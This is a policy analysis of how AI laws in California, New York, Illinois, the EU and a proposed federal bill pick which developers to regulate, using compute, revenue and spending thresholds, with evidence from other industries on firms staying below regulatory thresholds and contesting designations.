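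Developers now need only one calculation to find out whether they count as large in both states. This is an advantage, but it doesn't make revenue a better sign of danger than spending on compute. A laboratory that has spent $300 million on compute but sells nothing would have had all the duties under the original bill, and now has only the basic ones.

The amendments also extended some duties beyond large developers. The original bill covered only large developers, so a company that trained a model with 10^26 operations for $80 million would have had no duties. Under the amended law, that company has to publish the short report and report incidents.

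### New York's public register

New York's Act is unusual because it creates a register of the companies it covers. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), the state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large frontier developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, runs the scheme.

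Section 1428 of the Act, as written in New York State Senate bill S8828, forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must name only owners of 50% or more. Companies must renew the statement at least every two years.

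Section 1428 requires the office to publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed, without their contacts' details. The section is unclear on whether the list should include information about the developers' owners.

California has no such register, as Morrison Foerster notes. Its law is purely a general rule, although a large developer more or less reveals its status by publishing a safety framework. New York's official list turns coverage into designation, but the state doesn't have to judge a company dangerous before listing it. An entry means that the company has trained or started training a very large model, has a lot of revenue and has filed the required paperwork.

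The list could also be incomplete, because companies decide for themselves whether they need to register. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day that it fails to file, and demand the fees it owes. A year of fines would total $365,000, less than a tenth of a percent of any large developer's revenue. Other penalties may apply, but The Paypers reports that a spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that don't register. A company whose training compute is secret might avoid the office's notice, though this would be very hard for one that has publicly announced a huge model and billions in sales.

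### Illinois and the federal bill

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. According to The Paypers, it resembles the California law but adds independent audits of developers' compliance. Companies that operate in all three states will therefore have overlapping duties once it takes effect.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a federal regime. The text, dated 22 July 2026, is a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced, so it imposes no duties unless Congress passes it. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but divides frontier developers by both revenue and spending:

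| Category | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

A developer falls into one of the two higher categories only if it meets both conditions, counting its affiliates. A large developer would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it followed the framework. For a very large developer, a licensed verification organisation would also assess whether its precautions were good enough.

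These thresholds are lower than they look because they apply to three years of spending combined. A developer that spends $350 million a year reaches $1 billion before the end of the third year. The calculation is repeated on the first day of each month, so a fast-growing company could cross a threshold partway through a calendar year.

The bill would let an official in the Department of Commerce raise the thresholds but not lower them. The official would have to review them at least every two years and set them to include the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest. The official could pursue this risk-based aim only by removing developers from the law's coverage. If a new training method made models dangerous at 10^25 operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover their developers.

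The EU is more flexible because the Commission can raise or lower its thresholds. New York's office must report every year from 2028 and can recommend changes to the Act, but the legislature would have to make them.

### The case for covering companies by their spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should select companies without measuring their models. In their example, a law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development aimed at broadly capable AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and they leave open what duties covered developers should have.

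Training compute is an imperfect proxy for how dangerous a model is. No research shows that models trained with more than 10^26 operations are especially likely to cause a catastrophe. The threshold was a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4, on the assumption that developers would keep improving their models mainly by training them with more compute.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by working on a question for longer. The extra computing power is used each time somebody runs the model, so a threshold based on training compute doesn't count it. OpenAI also released o1-mini, which was much smaller and almost certainly below the threshold, but beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. A few months later o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both subjects. Developers can also run dozens or hundreds of small models together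 on a task, and such a group may be no safer than one large model.

Compute is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask how to count it when a training run fails and the developer restarts from an earlier point, or when a model continues to learn after release. They also ask whether to include the compute used to generate artificial training data. Existing laws seem to differ on this last question. The preamble to the AI Act includes that compute in a model's total, while New York's Act lists the original training run and later modifications but doesn't mention artificial data. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations for training and 4 × 10^25 to produce the data could be above or below New York's threshold, depending on how the office reads the Act.

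A compute threshold can miss a model but still cover the company that made it. OpenAI could make o1-mini without crossing the threshold of 10^26 operations, but it would still be a frontier developer if it had trained any other model that did. The law could then cover o1-mini by extending the company's duties to its smaller models. The weakness is more serious if a company makes a dangerous small model and has never trained a large one.

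A better reason to regulate whole companies is that some dangers don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a secret training method that a developer failed to protect. An employee might sabotage the developer's safety systems. Or the developer might own one model that can act skilfully on its own but lacks dangerous biological knowledge, and another that has the knowledge but little skill. Each might pass a safety test even though the two would be dangerous together. A law that attached duties only to particular models would not cover these dangers.

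Regulating companies also avoids the question of when a modified model becomes a new one. Developers constantly adjust their models, combine them and connect them to other software, so a law that requires a report for each new model has to define which changes make a model new. If a company must instead report every few months on everything it is training or using, it can draw the boundaries between models wherever it likes.

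### Why not test for danger directly?

Compute and spending are both proxies. A law could instead cover any developer whose model has dangerous abilities, but Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would reward developers for not testing for them.

Suppose a developer could test its model for $1 million, the test has a 30% chance of revealing a dangerous ability, and that finding would trigger legal duties costing $20 million. Testing would then cost the developer $7 million on average, including $6 million because of the law. If the developer already had those duties because of its size, testing would cost only $1 million. The incentive to avoid testing is especially harmful because the public depends heavily on developers' own tests to learn what new models can do.

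Dangerous abilities are also hard to define and measure, and may first appear during training, when developers know least about the model. One purpose of regulation is to find out which abilities are dangerous, so a law that applies only after somebody has found them comes too late. Ball and Ramakrishnan still think a trigger based on abilities might be reasonable for models that clearly show certain highly dangerous ones, as long as legislators write it cautiously.

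The problem is smaller if somebody other than the developer does the testing. The Commission can designate a model after an alert from its scientific panel, so a European developer can't be sure of avoiding designation by not testing its own model. Outsiders can test any model that is on sale or free to download, but they can't easily test one that a company uses only internally. A company may use its most capable model internally for months before it releases anything.

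Legislators can also use size to decide which developers must assess their models for dangerous capabilities, and then base those developers' other duties on the results. New York has taken roughly this approach by requiring large developers to describe, in a safety framework, how they define and assess dangerous levels of capability and how they reduce the risk when a model reaches them. These developers still have some reason to choose easy tests, but they cannot avoid the law by not testing.

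### What compute measures better than money

Critics of using compute to decide which developers are covered tend to overlook its advantages. Compute is a physical quantity that developers already plan and record, and can estimate before training starts. It doesn't depend on whether a model is released or makes money. Although small models have become far more capable, using more compute still generally produces a better model when the training method is the same.

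Spending is a broader measure than compute but has many of the same faults. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that compute will become a worse proxy if AI systems discover ways to train their successors with less of it. A developer that needed less compute would also need less money, so its spending could fall below the threshold too. Ball and Ramakrishnan could plausibly reply that companies at the frontier will keep spending heavily whatever the method, but a spending threshold could still miss a company that only wants to catch up cheaply.

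A threshold of $1 billion in research spending is also no easier to define than one of 10^26 operations. If a company buys chips for $3 billion and uses them for five years, partly for research and partly to serve customers, someone has to decide how much of the $3 billion counts as research spending this year. The U.S. House of Representatives bill counts amounts paid or incurred, regardless of their accounting treatment. That prevents one kind of manipulation, but someone still has to divide the costs between research and other uses.

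Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need updating less often, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. They also think attempts to split spending among subsidiaries would be obvious, because only five to ten American firms are at the frontier, and that courts already know how to treat related companies as one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the objection that their trigger would cover too few developers, and admit they have no very good answer to it. If dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, many smaller developers could pose a serious risk. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour spending heavily to protect infrastructure against attacks, and argue that the leading companies would need special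 rules even if dangerous abilities did spread.

### Four invented developers

The table applies each trigger to four imaginary companies. It assumes that each company's revenue and spending have stayed constant for three years, that a dollar buys 10^18 operations, and that all research spending counts towards the tests. Company D's model is very good at breaking into computer systems.

| | A | B | C | D |
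|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of largest model | 3 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^24 |
| Yearly revenue | $20 billion | $200 million | $5 billion | $50 million |
| Yearly AI research spending | $10 billion | $1.5 billion | $2 billion | $100 million |
| EU AI Act | Presumed systemic risk | Presumed systemic risk | Presumed systemic risk | Only if the Commission designates the model |
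| California and New York | Large | Basic duties only | Not covered | Not covered |
| New York's original test | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Federal bill | Very large | Large | Not covered | Not covered |
| $1 billion research test | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Dangerous-capability test | Depends on results | Depends on results | Depends on results | Covered, if somebody tests the model |

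Every size-based trigger covers A, so the choice between them matters only for the other three.

B is the low-revenue laboratory that the California and New York laws largely do not cover. It has trained a model two-thirds the size of A's, but investors fund most of its work. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, announced at the start that it would release no product before building a safe superintelligence. A laboratory that kept to such a plan could be at the frontier for years without significant revenue.

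B can also afford the extra duties. If they cost $5 million a year, that is 2.5% of its revenue but only a third of a percent of its research budget, and spending is a better measure of ability to pay for companies like this. The federal bill covers B as a large developer because B meets both its spending requirement and its low revenue requirement. But a laboratory with no revenue would fail the second requirement and have only the basic duties, however much it spent. Removing the revenue requirement would close that gap.

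C earns $5 billion a year but isn't covered by any American test based on 10^26 operations. If it has found an efficient way to train models as capable as A's, leaving it out is a serious omission. If its models are a generation behind, the EU is imposing duties for little benefit, and C can try to rebut the presumption. Its training compute doesn't reveal which is true. A spending test covers C in either case, which is reasonable if the duties are light reporting requirements and harder to justify if they are expensive.

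Lowering the thresholds would be a poor way to cover D. A research test would have to start below $100 million a year, and a compute test below 8 × 10^24 operations, which could bring in many harmless developers too. New York's old distillation rule wouldn't have covered D. If D had distilled its model from another developer's frontier model, the $8 million compute cost would have qualified D's model as a frontier model under the 2025 bill. But the bill imposed duties only on large developers, and D would have been far below the $100 million threshold for being one.

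Only an assessment of what the model can do would single D out. The Commission could make one, but it would have to show that the model's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A model built only for hacking also might not count as general-purpose. Under the federal bill, officials couldn't cover D even if they learned that its model was dangerous, because they would have no power to lower the thresholds.

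## Do firms stay below the line to avoid designation?

The four hypothetical developers had fixed amounts of compute and revenue, but real firms can change theirs. A firm near a threshold can grow past it and take on the duties, or hold back and avoid them. Economists have looked for firms that hold back among publicly traded companies, French employers, American banks and pig farms, because these groups are large enough for statistical analysis. Most of the thresholds they studied apply to every firm that crosses them, without publicly naming any, so the results are better evidence of how hard firms try to avoid duties than of how hard they would try to avoid a public label.

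### How researchers measure bunching

Bunching is an unusually large number of firms just below a threshold. To detect it, researchers estimate how many firms of each size there would be without the threshold. Firm sizes normally follow a smooth curve, with fewer firms at each larger size, so researchers can fit that curve to sizes well away from the threshold and use it to predict the numbers close by. They can also use the actual distribution from years when the rule wasn't in force.

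Suppose a rule applies to firms with 100 or more employees:

| Employees | Firms predicted | Firms observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–89 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 0 |
| 90–99 | 1,000 | 1,200 | +200 |
| 100–109 | 900 | 720 | −180 |
| 110–119 | 800 | 780 | −20 |
| 120–129 | 700 | 700 | 0 |

The band just below the threshold has 200 more firms, or 20%, than the curve predicts. These extra firms came from the two bands above the threshold, where the curve predicts 1,700 firms, so about 12% of the firms expected there stayed below it to avoid designation.

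The same figures give a rough estimate of what the duties cost. Suppose the largest firm that held back would otherwise have had 115 employees, and staying at 99 costs it $32,000 a year in lost profit. The firm would have grown if the duties cost much less than that, and even larger firms would have held back if the duties cost much more, so they must cost a firm of this size about $32,000 a year, counting managers' time and annoyance as well as fees. This estimate doesn't rely on firms' own reports of what regulation costs them, which they have a reason to exaggerate.

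### Companies that shrink on paper

A firm can stay below the line by changing its business, for example by building a smaller factory, or by lowering only the figure that the regulator looks at. In the second case, it avoids the duties that come with designation but remains as dangerous as before.

*Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2022) studies three thresholds for companies listed on American stock markets. Each is a level of public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders own.

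| Public float | What companies below it avoid | Years with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $25 million | Fuller disclosure | 1994–2007 |
| $75 million | An outside audit of their internal financial controls, and earlier filing deadlines | 2003–2007 |
| $700 million | Several reporting and audit duties, if they listed recently | 2012–2018 |

Companies bunched below all three thresholds while the rules were in force, but not before the rules began or after they ended. They also didn't bunch below three other levels that had no legal significance, so a general preference for certain numbers is unlikely to explain the pattern.

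The companies mostly got below the thresholds by replacing shares with debt. They increased dividends and share buybacks, and borrowed to replace the money they paid out. Companies just below a threshold also released more bad news in the second quarter of their financial year, when the float is measured, but not in the third. Ewens and colleagues found no significant change in investment, total assets or profitability. By these measures, reducing the float left the businesses largely unchanged, although the extra debt could itself make a company more likely to fail.

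A company that stays at the threshold has to borrow more than it would like, and the cost of doing so rises quickly as its preferred float moves further above the threshold. In the model, the cost to a company that would prefer a float of *z* but stays at the threshold *e* is proportional to (*z* − *e*)²/*z*. At the $75 million threshold, this gives about 0.3 for a company that would prefer $80 million and about 6.3 for an otherwise identical one that would prefer $100 million. The second company's cost is 20 times the first's, so it is much more likely to accept the duties. The cost of the duties equals this borrowing cost for a company that is indifferent between accepting them and staying at the threshold.

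Ewens and colleagues estimated that the disclosure and internal control rules together cost the median listed company 2.1% of its yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. They put the present value of all future costs at 4.1% of the company's market value. Both estimates depend on an earlier estimate of how much unwanted debt costs a company, so they are less certain than the finding that companies bunch below the threshold.

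Companies' estimates of such costs vary widely. In a survey about the earlier filing deadlines, 46 companies with a float of around $75 million expected to pay between $12,500 and $5 million, with a median of $125,000. The highest figure is almost 7% of the float, and Ewens and colleagues suspect a large upward bias.

Companies can also avoid the duties by never listing their shares. Ewens and colleagues used data on 21,066 start-ups with venture capital to calculate that removing all the costs they had estimated would have raised a start-up's yearly chance of listing after 2000 from 0.95% to 1.4%. The costs explain only 7.4% of the fall in listings since the 1990s. They found no sign that the costs drove many listed companies back into private ownership, perhaps because those companies had already paid the one-off costs of complying.

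An earlier study of the $75 million threshold found more real changes. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2008) compared how companies below the threshold and larger ones worth less than $150 million changed from 1999–2001, before the rules, to 2003–2005. Relative to the larger companies, the smaller ones came to invest less, pay out more cash and have fewer shares held by outsiders. They also disclosed more bad news and reported lower earnings in the quarter that counted toward the threshold.

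The status was hard to lose, which gave firms a reason to avoid crossing the line even once. Before December 2005, a company whose float had passed $75 million kept its status until both its float and its revenue had been below $25 million for two years in a row. Managers may also have wanted to avoid scrutiny of their own conduct. Gao and colleagues didn't try to separate this motive from the wish to save shareholders money.

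The two studies reach different conclusions about investment. Investment by small and larger companies might have diverged after 2001 for reasons unrelated to the rules, such as the collapse of technology shares. Gao and colleagues partly address this by showing that the incentive to hold back was weaker for companies further from the threshold. Ewens and colleagues compare only companies close to each threshold, which makes the groups more alike but leaves fewer companies to study, so they could have missed a modest fall in investment. The safest conclusion is that companies adjusted their finances and some may also have cut investment. The bunching at $75 million was fairly modest and had almost vanished by 2010–2015.

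### The French firms with 49 employees

The best-known case of bunching is in France, where firms cluster at exactly 49 employees. A firm that reaches 50 must set up a works council, which represents its staff, and a health and safety committee. It must also share profits with employees and follow stricter procedures for collective dismissals.

*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2012) estimates what these duties cost, using tax records of French firms from 1995 to 2007. About 12% of firms with 49 employees had the same number the next year, compared with 4% of those with 47 and 2% of those with 52. In the main estimate, the duties acted like a 2.3% tax on labour at every firm above the threshold. Firms that would otherwise have had up to about 59 employees preferred to stay at 49.

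Garicano and colleagues put the total loss at 3.4% of France's GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Most of the loss comes from larger firms, which pay the implicit tax on all their workers and so employ fewer people. If wages can't fall to compensate, some of the people they don't hire stay unemployed. Little of the loss comes from the bunching itself. They estimate that a firm that hires its fiftieth worker takes on costs equal to only about a fifth of one worker's yearly pay.

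The estimate assumes that firms report their size honestly and obey the law once they have 50 employees. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) challenged both assumptions in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*. Employers declare the number of employees in the tax records themselves. When Askenazy and colleagues recalculated each firm's size from social security records, which list every employee's pay and hours, using the same definition as the tax form, the spike at 49 disappeared.

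Innocent mistakes can't easily explain the difference. Many firms declared fewer workers than they had, but the share that did so jumped from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Firms that actually had 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on, which put the declared number at exactly 49.

A firm's legal duties depend on a different and more complicated count of employees than the number on its tax form, so a false number there doesn't change them. But hardly anybody outside the firm can make the legal count, so a trade union looking for firms without a works council has to rely on the declared number, which is often public. Askenazy and colleagues found that the share of firms with an active council, or trying to elect one, rose from around 25% to 60% once the declared size passed 49. A wrong number on the form brought no tax penalty,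 and tax inspectors gave it little attention.

The dispute isn't entirely settled. Garicano and colleagues also looked at social security records and still saw a jump at 50 in one measure, though a less clear one. They argue that their results hold because most of the estimated cost comes from there being fewer firms at every size above 50. But the pattern of errors and Askenazy and colleagues' matching of definitions make misreporting the better explanation for most of the spike. A companion paper, *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022), followed firms over time and found that the threshold may have only limited effects on growth.

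If these findings are right, the firms kept growing, and the rules damaged the economy less than critics feared. The rules also protected workers less than legislators intended, because thousands of employees went without a council they were legally entitled to.

### How big banks lower their scores at year-end

A complicated risk score is harder to control than a headcount, but banks can control some of the figures that go into it. Naylor (2024) notes that global banks report the data for their scores only as of the end of the financial year. A bank can therefore lower its score by cutting some business in December and resuming it in January, a practice known as window dressing.

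Suppose a bank would score 235 on an ordinary day, which means it must hold a capital buffer of 1.5% of its risk-weighted assets. If its score fell six points to 229, the buffer would be 1%. With €800 billion of risk-weighted assets, the bank would then need €4 billion less capital. It could lower its score that much by cutting only its privately negotiated derivatives. These count for a fifteenth of the overall score, so reducing its share of the world total from 4% to 3.1% would be enough.

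*Behind the scenes of the beauty contest* (Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, 2019) found that systemically important banks reduce a range of activities at year-end, which lowers their buffers. The reductions were larger at banks with more to gain from them and at banks whose balance sheets were easier to adjust. This makes it less likely that the banks were only following a seasonal slowdown in business, since there is no obvious reason for such a slowdown to be strongest at the banks that benefit most from a lower score.

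Federal Reserve economists Jared Berry, Akber Khan and Marcelo Rezende found a similar pattern among American global banks. Those banks' scores fell in the fourth quarter, mainly because the banks cut the face value of their privately negotiated derivatives. These contracts are convenient to cut because two banks can cancel offsetting ones without giving up much business.

Window dressing also raises the scores of banks that don't do it. If one bank holds €10 trillion of €100 trillion in derivatives, its share is 10%. If its rivals cut their holdings by a combined €10 trillion in December, its share rises to 11.1% even though its own holdings haven't changed. Naylor warns that a few banks' window dressing can change every bank's capital requirements and put the wrong banks on the list.

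The year-end cuts can affect the banks' customers. In the published version of their paper, *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (2022), Behn and colleagues note that markets may work less well if big banks withdraw some services at the same time. A company that needs a short-term loan on 31 December may find it more expensive or harder to get than it would two weeks later.

Regulators could remove most of the incentive by using averages over the whole year, as the Basel Committee proposed in March 2024. To lower its score by the same amount, a bank would then have to keep its derivatives down for most of the year, so the lower score would reflect a real reduction.

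### When firms really stay small

American banks with nearly $10 billion in assets had a reason to stop growing after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Above that line they had to run stress tests, accept lower fees on debit-card payments and deal with an additional consumer regulator. *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry* (Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti, 2021) compared growth near the line before and after the Act.

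Banks slowed their growth as they approached $10 billion in assets, mostly by taking in deposits more slowly. They cut back on buying securities rather than on lending, and earned a lower return on assets. But of the 93 banks that had reached at least $8 billion before 2015, only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016.

Most of the others waited until they could cross the line in one jump by buying another bank. Much of the cost of crossing is the same for a bank with $10.1 billion in assets as for one with $13 billion, and the larger bank can spread it over more business. After the Act, banks that sped up their growth through such acquisitions bought larger and riskier banks, so the threshold first delayed growth and then encouraged banks to take more risk when they grew.

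Counting the banks below the line would not reveal this second effect, and a count taken in 2012 would have made the first effect look more permanent than it was. The evidence is also somewhat fragile, because when Ballew and colleagues compared each bank only with its own past, the estimated effects were about the same size but too imprecise to rule out chance.

On pig farms, the avoidance lasted longer and had a measurable effect on the harm. In 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency tightened its rules on how large livestock farms handle manure. For farms that fatten pigs for slaughter, the line stayed at 2,500 animals. *Stricter Rules Prompt Livestock Producers To Choose Farm Size* (Sneeringer and Key, 2012) compares farm sizes around that line using the 2002 and 2007 agricultural censuses.

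In 2002, the number of farms at each size changed smoothly around the line of 2,500 animals. By 2007, it dropped sharply at the line, although farms in general had become larger. Sneeringer and Key estimated that 8% of the farms near the line that might have come under the rules had avoided them by staying just below it, and up to 23% in some states. These farms gave up the lower cost per animal that comes with size.

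*Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations* (Sneeringer and Key, 2011) found that few of the pig farms just below the size threshold for regulation had shrunk. Most of the avoidance came from new farms that entered just below the threshold. Building a barn for 2,400 pigs is cheaper than building one for 3,000 and leaving part of it empty. A study that followed only existing farms would have missed most of the effect.

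Researchers led by Chen-Ti Chen and Gabriel Lade later studied how this affected water quality in Iowa, which raises about a third of America's pigs. They matched pig farm records from 2000–2012 to readings from pollution monitors downstream. According to Ohio State University's *Study Uncovers the Impact of Clean Water Act Regulations on Water Quality* (2025), ammonia fell by 6–8% downstream of the largest farms, which the rules covered, with the largest drops during heavy rain, when manure is most likely to wash off the land.

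But the rules also encouraged many small and medium-sized farms to enter the industry below the line, which offset the gain. Overall, the researchers couldn't distinguish the effect on water quality from zero. Harmful activity had moved to exempt farms, as Kaplow's argument predicts, so comparing covered and uncovered farms would have made the policy look successful.

### Shrinking out of the category

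All these thresholds are fixed numbers. When officials designate a firm by judgement instead, it has no number to stay below. To have the designation removed, it must persuade the officials or a court that it no longer belongs in the category, or never did.

GE Capital, General Electric's finance arm, took the first route. The Financial Stability Oversight Council designated it in July 2013. In April 2015 General Electric announced that it would sell most of the business, and in June 2016 the Council removed the designation. By then GE Capital had cut its assets by more than half, relied much less on short-term borrowing and no longer owned an American bank.

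This was a real reduction, and it directly addressed the Council's worries. If GE Capital had collapsed in late 2016, it would have done far less damage than in 2013. But it isn't clear how much of the reduction was caused by the designation. GE Capital had nearly brought down General Electric in 2008, and many shareholders wanted the company to return to making engines and turbines. General Electric explained that large lenders that depend on borrowing from markets could no longer earn acceptable returns. Stricter regulation was one reason, and higher funding costs since the crisis were another.

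Wells Fargo, which was already on the list of global systemically important banks, bought a large part of GE Capital's commercial lending business. Moving the risk to a firm with more capital and closer supervision was probably an improvement, but the financial system shrank by much less than GE Capital did.

### Fighting the designation in court

The insurer MetLife sued in January 2015, a month after the Council designated it. It argued that it would face capital rules designed for banks, which its rivals wouldn't have to meet, and that it would have to charge more for its policies or earn less on them. Almost all the harm it described came from the duties that came with designation, and it didn't claim that customers would think worse of an insurer on the Council's list.

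In March 2016 a federal judge struck down MetLife's designation. The judge found that the Council had ignored the cost to MetLife and hadn't assessed how likely the company was to get into financial trouble, although the Council's own guidance had promised such an assessment. The judge also found that the Council had assumed MetLife's failure would damage other firms, but hadn't properly estimated their losses. The government appealed, then dropped the appeal in January 2018.

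Two months before the ruling, MetLife had announced that it would separate much of its American retail business, and its chief executive gave the regulatory environment as one of the reasons. MetLife completed the separation in 2017 even though it had won, which suggests that the plan made sense for other reasons too. But the appeal was still pending, so MetLife still faced the threat of designation.

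The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on "very large online platforms", those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society, pay for independent audits and publish a searchable archive of their advertisements. The European Commission designated the German fashion retailer Zalando and Amazon's online store in April 2023, and both sued within a few months to challenge their designations.

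Zalando sells its own stock alongside other sellers' goods, and the Act's platform rules concern only the other sellers' part of the business. Zalando therefore argued that only about 30 million of its 83 million monthly users should count. The EU's General Court rejected this argument in September 2025 because Zalando couldn't show which users had seen the other sellers' offers, so the Commission was entitled to count all of them. The ruling gives platforms a reason to keep better records, and makes it risky for a firm to rely on a favourable estimate it can't support with data.

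Zalando also objected to the suggestion that a shop selling selected clothes and shoes posed a systemic risk. This is closer to a complaint about stigma, because it concerns what the designation implies about the company. The court replied that online marketplaces can help sellers of dangerous or illegal products reach a large part of the EU's population. It was defending designating platforms by size on the ground that size makes such harm widespread, whether or not a particular shop is careful.

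Amazon complained that the Commission had unfairly singled it out, since it wasn't the largest retailer in any EU country where it operated and its bigger rivals had not been designated. It also argued that the duty to keep a public advertising archive would reveal valuable information to competitors. A judge suspended that duty in September 2023, but the EU's highest court restored it in March 2024. The General Court dismissed Amazon's main case in November 2025. It accepted that the duties interfere with Amazon's freedom to do business, but found that protecting consumers and the public justified them.

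Both companies kept their designation after losing, and both said they would appeal to the EU's highest court. Neither has reduced its user numbers to get below 45 million. A retailer that turned away a third or more of its customers would lose far more than it could save on audits.

### Have AI developers held back?

No public evidence shows that an AI developer has limited its training, delayed a release or skipped a test to avoid triggering legal obligations. The laws are very new, and a developer that did this would have little reason to announce it, so the lack of evidence doesn't prove much.

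A fall in a firm's training compute wouldn't prove that it was avoiding designation. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than it had for GPT-4.5 a few months earlier. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had found that it could improve a model more cheaply by using extra compute in the later stages of training, where the model practises reasoning. Epoch AI also said that OpenAI was under pressure to release something soon, and that applying these methods to a smaller model was quicker than scaling them up to one as large as GPT-4.5.

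Avoidance is also an unlikely motive because California's and New York's laws weren't yet in force. And if GPT-4.5 had crossed the line of 10^26 operations, keeping GPT-5 below that line wouldn't have exempted OpenAI from those laws.

Some companies have kept products out of a whole jurisdiction. In July 2024 Meta said it wouldn't release its upcoming image-and-text models in the EU because of what it called an unpredictable regulatory environment. The dispute behind the decision was mostly about data protection and whether Meta could train on Europeans' posts. The case shows that a large developer will withhold a release for legal reasons, but it doesn't show that any developer has trained a smaller model to stay below a threshold.

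The bunching method won't answer the question soon. With perhaps ten developers near the frontier, a smooth curve might predict one whose largest model is just below 10^26 operations. Three or more would fall there by chance about 8% of the time, so finding three would be only weak evidence of avoidance. Many developers also keep their training compute secret, and outsiders' estimates are too rough to tell a model just below the line from one just above it. Internal documents or an employee's testimony would be better evidence.

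Studies of other industries still give some idea of which developers might stay below the line. The leading developers are unlikely to, because a company that wants to train with 10^27 operations would have to give up nine-tenths of that compute to stay under 10^26. Holding back makes most sense for a developer that would otherwise finish slightly above the line and doesn't expect to go much further. New companies may also plan to stay below the line from the start, as the pig farmers did, in which case an observer would see no change in their behaviour.

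A developer could stay below the line by training a smaller model, arranging its work so that less of it counts, or reporting a falsely low figure. The French evidence suggests that false reporting is a serious possibility where outsiders can't check the number and the penalty is small. Training compute is at least as hard for outsiders to check as the size of a French firm's workforce, and New York's fines for failing to register are small.

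## Do investors treat a designation as bad news or as a promise of rescue?

Firms that hold back to stay below a threshold presumably expect designation to cost them money. If they are right, a firm's shares should fall when regulators name it. But investors might welcome the news if they take it to mean the state would never let the firm fail. Economists have tested this mostly on banks and insurers, by studying the prices of their shares and debt around the announcement.

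### How an event study works

The usual method is called an event study. Researchers take a share's daily returns from a period before the announcement, often 150 or 250 trading days, and estimate its normal relation to the market:

share's return = α + β × market's return + unexplained part

Here β measures how strongly the share moves with the market, and α is its expected return on a day when the market doesn't move. Researchers use the formula to predict the share's return on each day around the announcement. They subtract the prediction from the actual return to get the abnormal return, then add up the abnormal returns over several days. For a share with an α of zero and a β of 1.2, the calculation might be:

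| Day | Market | Predicted | Actual | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day before | +0.5% | +0.6% | +0.4% | −0.2% |
| Announcement | −1.0% | −1.2% | −3.0% | −1.8% |
| Day after | +1.0% | +1.2% | +1.7% | +0.5% |
| Total | +0.5% | +0.6% | −0.9% | −1.5% |

The share price fell by 0.9%, but it would have been expected to rise by 0.6% with the market, so the estimated effect is −1.5%. For a bank worth €40 billion, that is a loss of €600 million in market value.

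An event study measures only what investors learn on the days studied, so it understates the effect of designation if the news leaks earlier. Suppose designation reduces a bank's value by 5%, and investors already think it is 80% likely. The bank's shares will have fallen 4% before the announcement and will fall only another 1% when the list comes out, so the study would find a fifth of the true effect. If regulators unexpectedly leave the bank off the list, its shares should rise by about 4%.

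Other news on the same day is just as troublesome. The Financial Stability Board published its first official list of global banks on 4 November 2011, the same week that Greece's prime minister called and then abandoned a referendum on his country's rescue. Subtracting the market's movement doesn't remove the effect of this news, because it mattered more to banks than to the average company. Studying many banks doesn't help much either, because the list named them all on the same day and unrelated news could have moved all their shares together.

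Researchers often study creditors using credit default swaps (CDS), which insure a lender against a borrower's default. The CDS spread is the yearly price of this insurance. At a spread of 100 basis points, insuring €10 million of debt costs €100,000 a year. The spread rises when default looks more likely or rescue looks less likely.

### The EU's list of nationally important banks

The European Banking Authority published the first EU-wide list of nationally important banks on 25 April 2016. Andrieș and colleagues measured the abnormal changes in the share prices of 54 listed banks and the CDS spreads of 40. The CDS changes are percentages of the spread itself, so an increase of 1.3% raises a spread of 100 basis points to 101.3.

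| Period | Shares | CDS spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the announcement | −1.04% | +1.3% |
| Next day | +1.20% | −0.2% |
| Three days before to three days after | +3.26% | −3.6% |
| The five days after | +0.82% | +0.6% |

They conclude that investors first worried about the new duties and then changed their minds, perhaps because they came to see the listed banks as too big to fail.

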